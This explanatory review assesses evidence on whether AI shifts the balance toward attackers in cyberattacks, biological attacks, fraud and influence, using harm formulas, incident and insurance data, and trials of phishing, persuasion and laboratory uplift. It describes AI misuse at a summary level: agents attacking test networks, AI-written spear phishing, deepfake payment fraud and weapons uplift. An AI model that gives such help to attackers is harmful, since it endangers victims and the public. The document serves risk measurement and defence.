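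In a narrative review, writers can include evidence that doesn't fit a formula, such as a company's account of one unusual attack, and explain why studies disagree. Extensive review makes them less likely to miss something important or rely on one group's opinion.

Readers of a narrative review can't see how much weight each piece of evidence received, or work out how the conclusion should change when a new study appears. If the next trial finds that AI triples novices' success, a reader of the ministry's estimate can replace one number in the formula and recalculate. It is best to publish both, and to use the review to explain where each number came from and what the formula leaves out.

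### Why averaging verdicts fails

Counting the studies that favor each side, or averaging their results, is misleading when the studies measure different things. Suppose paired trials find that AI multiplies an attack's chance of success by 0.8, because defenders gain more than attackers, and a survey of experts suggests that the number of attempts will triple. Counting gives one study for each side, and averaging 0.8 and 3 gives 1.9, which doesn't estimate anything. Multiplying them gives an estimate that total harm will be 2.4 times as large, if the loss per successful attack stays the same.

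Within a term, the analyst can reasonably average the results of two trials that measure the same endpoint with similar people and AI models, giving more weight to the more precise one. The analyst can also average the results of several complete models if they all answer the same question. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends this and cites weather forecasting, where averages weighted by each model's past performance have produced better forecasts than the unweighted results.

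Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but nobody has a long record of correct and incorrect forecasts of AI-assisted attacks. For now, the weights in an average would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion of each model, so it is better to show the separate results next to the average, especially if they differ on the direction of the effect.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An expert's estimate may add little to a trial's result if the expert already knows that result. Suppose a trial gives a success multiplier of 1.2, with a range of 0.6 to 2.4, and a panel whose members have all read about the trial then gives the same estimate and range. Combining the two as if they were independent narrows the range to about 0.74 to 2.0, although nobody has learned anything new. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the correct range is about 0.62 to 2.3, which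 is only slightly narrower than the trial's own.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that experts struggle to make informed estimates without data, so a completely independent panel that had read nothing would be of little use. The analyst can instead count each piece of evidence only once. One way is to ask the experts for their estimates before they see the trial's results. Another is to ask them only about what the trial couldn't measure, such as how much better professional criminals would do than students. A third is to let the experts take the trial into account and then use their estimate in place of the trial's.

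An analyst can also count the same effect twice by including it in two terms. Suppose AI lets a gang send twice as many fraudulent emails per hour, and the analyst counts this as a doubling of attempts. If the success multiplier comes from a trial that counted how many people each participant fooled in an hour, it already includes the effect of the extra emails. Multiplying the two would count that effect twice, so the analyst needs a success rate per email instead. To avoid similar double counting, Murray and colleagues sometimes assumed that attackers always evaded defenses, because their estimates for other steps already included the risk of detection.

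### Whether the numbers are too precise

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) includes a calculation that looks more certain than it is. Kim and Potluri estimated the chance that a small AI model's instructions for making chemical or biological weapons would work, and multiplied it by the average number of casualties in past attacks. For the nerve agent sarin, this came to 18.94 casualties per incident. They then multiplied by 30, the number of US mass murders in 2017, to get 568.17 expected casualties a year.

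Multiplying by 30 assumes that every mass murderer would try to use sarin. If one person a year tried, the result would be about 19. The success rates are also uncertain. For anthrax, the automated method gave a 1.18 percent chance of success, while two expert raters gave 16.5 percent, 14 times as high. Kim and Potluri call the score an order-of-magnitude estimate, so reporting it to five digits is misleading.

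More detail can make this problem worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a workshop whose participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. If most of the numbers in a 50-step model are guesses, the result can depend heavily on guesses that few readers will check, even though the model may look more scientific than one with three terms.

A judgment stated without numbers is still uncertain, however. A statement that AI "significantly increases" the threat to hospitals can mean a 20 percent rise or a tenfold one, and people who disagree about the size may not notice. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain estimates because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. If one analyst thinks attempted attacks will double and another thinks they will stay the same, the two analysts know what to investigate.

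An estimate with a wide range can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose the health ministry could halve ransomware losses by spending $5 million a year on backups. The backups would pay for themselves if losses would otherwise exceed $10 million, and the estimated probability of that is about 95 percent. A $20 million program with the same effect would pay for itself only if losses would otherwise exceed $40 million, and the probability of that is about 16 percent. The ministry should buy the backups and reject the larger program, even though estimated losses range from $8.6 million to $67 million.

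Analysts should round their results to the precision the evidence supports. The ministry's report should therefore say that AI will probably double or triple losses, but that anything from a slight fall to a sevenfold rise is possible. Sometimes analysts should give no number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied its formula to both cyberattacks and biological attacks, and concluded that the biological evidence was too thin to support a quantitative threshold. The attempt was still useful because it identified which evidence was missing.

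## What the evidence supports in cyberattack, biology, and fraud and influence

Cyberattack is the only one of the three domains with both many experiments and many recorded incidents to check them against. In September 2026 the incidents did not match the experiments. AI agents had been completing simulated attacks on company networks since April, but Martin reported that real attacks had not risen in step with the record number of patches.

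The incident figures changed within weeks. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance companies. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30 and 100 percent. Eleven companies gave figures for incidents or critical cases, ranging from no change at Sophos and Huntress to a tripling at Sygnia. The median is a rise of about two-thirds, but this is only a rough guide because some companies compared October with a year earlier and others with the rest of 2026.

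Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). If the incidents were independent, the 95 percent range for the increase would be 1.6-fold to 3.1-fold, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But one gang can use the same flaw against dozens of companies, so the true range is wider.

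Attacks may already have been rising when Martin wrote. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks between July and September, the most in any quarter. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) puts the number for the same three months at almost 3,000.

### Why incident counts mislead

A successful attack enters these records only if somebody discovers it and reports it:

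Recorded incidents = attempts × chance of success × share discovered × share reported

Bengio and colleagues say that rising attack counts up to 2025 could not show how much AI had contributed, partly because detection had improved. For example, if recorded incidents rise by two-thirds while better monitoring raises the share of intrusions that victims discover from 50 to 60 percent, the actual number of intrusions has risen by only about 39 percent.

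Unreported attacks can hide a trend or create a false one. *Ransomware's invisible majority* (Sandle, 2026) describes research that found a 77 percent increase in previously undisclosed ransomware claims. If more victims are keeping quiet, counts of disclosed attacks will understate the growth in attacks.

Counts of attacks can also be too low because some intrusions are discovered late. Intruders were inside the credit agency Equifax for 76 days in 2017 before it noticed them, so a count made that June would have missed one of the largest data thefts in US history. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its counts of exploited flaws can change as researchers discover past incidents.

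The October counts of requests for help may also include the same break-in several times, because a victim that one company turns away presumably calls another. On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Counts of cases handled are too low, because a company with no spare staff can't take on more. The 72 percent rise in incidents at the consultancy Kroll is therefore better evidence than the threefold rise in requests at Wiz, a cloud security company.

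Even a perfect count would not show how many attacks happened because of AI. Palmer's report links the rise in ransomware to a rivalry between two gangs, The Gentlemen and Qilin, which might have broken out without AI. Marsh's cyber practice leader for the US and Canada attributes a significant number of Marsh clients' incidents to AI. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. But an intruder who used AI might have got in without it.

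### What the losses add

Researchers can use loss records to check whether more incidents mean more harm. Incidents at the security company Rapid7 rose 41 percent, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Suppose a company handles 10 severe incidents that cost $2 million each and 90 minor ones that cost $50,000 each, for a total of $24.5 million. If incidents rise to 141 and all the additional ones are minor, losses rise about 8 percent, to $26.6 million.

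Attackers may also earn less from each victim. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 percent of victims paid when the gang CL0P first stole data from many companies at once, in 2021, and argues that such campaigns have since become less effective. A gang can therefore break into more companies without collecting more money, although the victims still pay for the cleanup.

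Insurance data reach the public slowly. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, reports that the overall frequency of claims at the cyber insurer Coalition was fairly stable from 2022 through 2025. This is evidence against a large effect from the chatbots of those years, but the data don't cover the agents of 2026. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, reports falling insurance prices in September. The lower prices could mean that insurers expected few losses, or only that they were competing for customers.

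Insurance claims records also don't show AI's share of the losses. The insurer Allianz says that most AI-related losses fall under other labels, such as cyber or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit software flaws. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). The monthly rate of exploited flaws therefore rose by about two-thirds.

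Figures from the security company VulnCheck are more encouraging for defenders. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, even as more flaws were published. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concludes that frontier AI is currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

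That conclusion leaves out much of what attackers do. Criminals don't announce the flaws they find with AI, so most of the 1,061 were found by people who wanted them fixed. Google's researchers also think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches and attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Such attacks can succeed no matter who found the flaw. However, Google has identified one exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first.

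The two data sets also use very different criteria. VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, almost five times Google's monthly rate. Comparing last year's figure from one with this year's from the other would show a large change that never happened. VulnCheck's data end in June, before the increase in October.

### Fast and slow defenders

In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Few organizations patch that fast. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

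The table shows how long three companies are exposed if attacks begin 30 days or four days after disclosure. The 30-day figure is invented to represent a slower attacker, and the four-day figure matches the BeyondTrust case.

| Time taken to install the patch | Days exposed if attacks begin on day 30 | Days exposed if attacks begin on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 0 | 10 |
| 60 days | 30 | 56 |

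Faster attacks make no difference to the company that patches in two days. The company that takes two weeks goes from no exposure to ten days, and exposure nearly doubles for the one that takes 60 days. This supports the paper's warning that slow organizations can't protect themselves just by catching up with today's best practice.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers, even though Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. Measuring the harm by what the criminals earned would have missed almost all of it.

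Large or rich organizations can still be slow to fix security flaws. Equifax had a security executive, regular audits and a warning from the US government about the flaw that intruders later used. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Equifax had not acted on an audit from years earlier that recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of its systems.

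Like Irregular, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that cheap AI agents will expose many organizations to attack that skilled criminals used to ignore. It adds that AI could make arrests less likely. Investigators often identify attackers by their working hours, reused code and other habits, and an AI agent that writes new code around the clock leaves fewer such clues.

### How confident to be about cyberattack

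The argument for confidently concluding that AI favors attackers is that several methods with different weaknesses produce similar results. AI agents can take over a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars or less, attackers exploit some flaws within days of disclosure, and most of the companies Reuters surveyed saw the increase in attacks expected from those results. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so more criminals will soon have capable agents.

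People who make this case assume that October was not just one bad month and that AI caused much of the increase. They also need to show that attacks succeed more often, not only that criminals attempt more of them.

Skeptics can reply that Sophos and Huntress saw no increase, that severe incidents at Rapid7 did not rise, and that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely than others to end in an attack. They can also argue that defenders' gains take longer to arrive. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI into their work, but only after a dangerous transition. The skeptics' case depends on fixes reaching the machines that need them, and much of their best evidence predates October.

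In the harm formula, the number of attempts has probably risen, though nobody has counted them. The chance of success has probably risen against organizations that take weeks to patch. For companies that write their own software and can update it remotely, AI's help in finding flaws may outweigh its help to attackers. The average loss per incident may have fallen, because much of the growth seems to be in minor incidents.

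The evidence therefore supports moderate confidence that AI has shifted the balance toward attackers for organizations that patch slowly. For organizations that patch quickly, it is unclear which way the balance has shifted. The evidence supports higher confidence that total harm rose in late 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

Insurers could test this split with data they may already have. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who patch within a week and 10,000 who take more than a month, and each group normally makes 200 claims a year. If claims rise to 220 in the fast group and 400 in the slow one, they have grown by a factor of 1.1 in the fast group and 2 in the slow one. The slow group's growth factor is about 1.8 times the fast group's, with a 95 percent range of about 1.4 to 2.3. Comparing each group with its own past removes the effect of any lasting differences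 between them. If claims grew equally in both groups, the case for separate verdicts would be much weaker. Researchers would still need paired trials with current agents to measure how much of any difference AI caused.

### Biology: the attacker's side

Estimates of the number of attempted biological attacks come only from expert judgment, but researchers have partly measured the chance of success. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, a pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. To apply this to real attackers in late 2026, an analyst has to allow for better models, different people and the steps the trial left out. If those differences could change the result by a factor of three in either direction, the range widens to between 0.4 and 5.

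Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on uplift mixed. One study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with safe stand-ins for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found small effects or none. The earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and quickly became outdated.

AI can also contribute through tools other than chatbots. Researchers have used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. Such tools matter more to trained scientists than to novices like those in the laboratory trial. But AI-generated designs often fail, and someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

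Some of these gaps will be hard to close. A realistic study of weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and publishing it could help an attacker. Governments also classify much of the relevant data.

### How response time enters the estimate

Network defenders mostly try to stop attacks from succeeding, but much of the defense in biology begins after the attacker has released the pathogen. AI therefore helps defenders in biology mainly by reducing the loss term of the harm formula. A paired trial that measured only whether attacks succeeded would miss that help.

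Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every *T* days, responding *t* days sooner divides the number of cases at that point by

2^(t ÷ T)

When cases double every week, an alarm that comes two weeks earlier means a quarter as many cases at the start of the response. If the final toll fell in proportion, this would offset a fourfold increase in attackers' chance of success. The benefit depends on whether officials act on the alarm.

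Vaccines take much longer. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. Britain authorized the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, 326 days after the sequence came out. The world did not reach a billion doses until late April 2021, almost five months later.

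An AI system that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days. To make a large difference, AI would have to shorten clinical trials, manufacturing or distribution, or help scientists prepare vaccines before an outbreak. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Meeting that goal would save far more time than faster design could, but much of the time saved would depend on factories and regulators.

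Without a trial of defenders, an analyst might assume that AI reduces losses by anywhere from zero to three-quarters. Combining that range with the range for success gives a multiplier on expected harm of between 0.1 and 5, before accounting for any change in the number of attempts. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the harm or greatly increased it.

### Why a quiet record says so little in biology

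Cybersecurity companies can compare thousands of incidents from one month with thousands from another, but biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people are too rare to compare this way.

Experts' median estimate of the annual risk of such an epidemic is 0.3 percent at baseline and 1.5 percent if AI matches a team of virologists. The chance of a decade without one is 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk fivefold.

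Smaller events could give earlier warning. Companies that make DNA could count suspicious orders, and police could count foiled plots in which someone had asked an AI model for help. These counts would have the same problems as cyber incident counts, including that they can rise just because detection improves, but they would at least include some cases.

AI has probably made some steps of a biological attack easier, but there is still too little evidence to say with confidence whether the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted in either direction. The most useful new study would be a trial of AI-assisted outbreak detection, because defenders' gains are the least tested part of the estimate. A new laboratory trial with current AI would be nearly as useful, because finding a large gain for novices could also change the judgment.

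### Fraud: from a click to a payment

AI can write a convincing phishing email, but how much this helps a criminal depends on what the criminal would have sent otherwise. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested emails on 101 people in four groups. In the group that received a generic message, 12 percent clicked a link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56 percent for emails that AI produced with a person's help.

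AI-written emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as generic messages and about as many as emails written by experts, whose time costs far more. With about 25 people per group, the click rates for the AI and expert emails each have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The study therefore shows that AI has a large advantage over generic spam, but it can't show whether AI or the experts wrote better emails.

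The study measured clicks but not payments, and not everyone who clicks loses money. Suppose only very trusting people click on generic messages, and 2 percent of them go on to pay. Suppose convincing messages also attract more careful people, so only 0.5 percent of those who click pay. The share of emails that lead to a payment would then rise from 0.24 to 0.27 percent, about an eighth, even though clicks rose 4.5-fold. These payment rates are hypothetical, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

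People are also poor at recognizing synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, 48.9 to 62.1, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants in such studies usually know that some of the material is fake, while an employee on a video call with the boss has no reason to suspect it. According to Bengio and colleagues, people who know about AI or use it often are just as easy to deceive.

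A company can protect itself without spotting the fake, however. Woods describes an employee who transferred $190,000 after a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive. The employee checked the payment instructions, but with a law firm the criminals had invented. Calling the chief executive on a number the company already had would probably have exposed the fraud. A good defender trial should measure whether fraudulent payments go through, because a test of whether people recognize fakes would miss this protection.

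Insurance claims data come closer to measuring harm. In late 2025, the insurer Coalition saw a 30 percent rise in the frequency of claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into an email inbox. The increase continued into 2026 and stands out because overall claims had been stable. Woods points to growing evidence that AI contributed, since it can write the phishing message, steal the login details and search the inbox for valuable information. One example, an AI-enabled phishing service called EvilTokens, emerged only in February 2026, so it can't explain the rise in late 2025.

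The trials and the claims together support moderate confidence that AI has shifted the balance in fraud toward offense. Bengio and colleagues' review of earlier records is compatible with this, judging that AI very likely contributed to the increase in phishing and deepfakes. A four-cell phishing study that counted attempted payments could overturn the conclusion about fraud if it found that AI filters and payment checks stop most of the additional attacks.

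### Influence: from a survey answer to a changed decision

Studies of AI persuasion have tested far more people than studies of AI phishing. Bengio and colleagues summarize seven persuasion experiments, three of which compare AI with humans. The effects are given in percentage points, and most are changes in how much people agreed with a statement.

| Topic | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans | AI ÷ human |
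|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 | 0.9 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 | 1.9 |

The last column comes closest to measuring uplift, because a propagandist without AI would use human writers. On political subjects, AI was about as persuasive as people. The largest experiment, with 76,977 participants, found that conversations with AI moved opinions on policy by 12 points, but it had no human comparison, so it doesn't show how much a propagandist gains from AI.

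In influence campaigns, AI may help mainly by making content cheaper, but distribution often costs more than writing. If a campaign spends $10,000 on writing and $90,000 on reaching people, eliminating the writing cost cuts its budget by only 10 percent.

A campaign that changes survey answers may also have little effect on an election. If it reaches 1 percent of voters and moves their answers by 9 percentage points, and a third of that effect lasts until they vote, the overall shift is 0.03 points. Opponents may also be running their own campaigns. Some effects do last. In an experiment with 2,190 people, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the reduction persisted two months later. That result also shows how AI could help defenders counter false beliefs.

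Outside the laboratory, AI companies' investigations of influence campaigns have found little evidence that people widely shared the campaigns' content. Only about 1 percent of social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated, though this figure is too low if reviewers fail to recognize AI-generated posts. There are no loss records to check these findings against, because people don't file insurance claims over changed votes.

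The evidence supports only low confidence that AI has shifted the balance between attackers and defenders in influence campaigns. To reach a firmer conclusion, researchers would need a field experiment that compares AI-written and human-written campaigns with the same budget, includes opposing messages, and measures what people do months later. Running one on a real election would be unethical, so researchers would have to use a consumer decision or a charity appeal instead.

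### The three domains compared

The judgments in the table describe the situation in early December 2026. Fraud and influence share a column but have separate verdicts.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Fraud and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts** | Probably rising, but nobody has counted them | Expert judgment only | Fraud: inferred from claims. Influence: known campaigns only |
| **Chance of success** | Many tests of attackers, few against active defenders | Tests of attackers on parts of the task | Clicks and survey answers, seldom payments or votes |
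| **Loss per success** | Partial records from insurers and security companies | No measurement of AI's effect on outbreak response | Fraud: insurance claims. Influence: none |
| **Judgment on the balance** | Toward offense for slow-patching organizations, unclear for fast ones | Direction unknown | Fraud: toward offense. Influence: no clear shift |
| **Confidence** | Moderate for slow organizations, low for fast ones | Low | Fraud: moderate. Influence: low |
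| **Study most likely to change it** | Claims from fast and slow patchers, with paired trials of current agents | Trial of AI-assisted outbreak detection | Fraud: four-cell study of payments. Influence: long field experiment |
| **When to review it** | When downloadable models match GPT-6 Astra, or by mid-2027 | After the next large laboratory or detection trial | When AI can run whole scams cheaply, or when new claims data appear |
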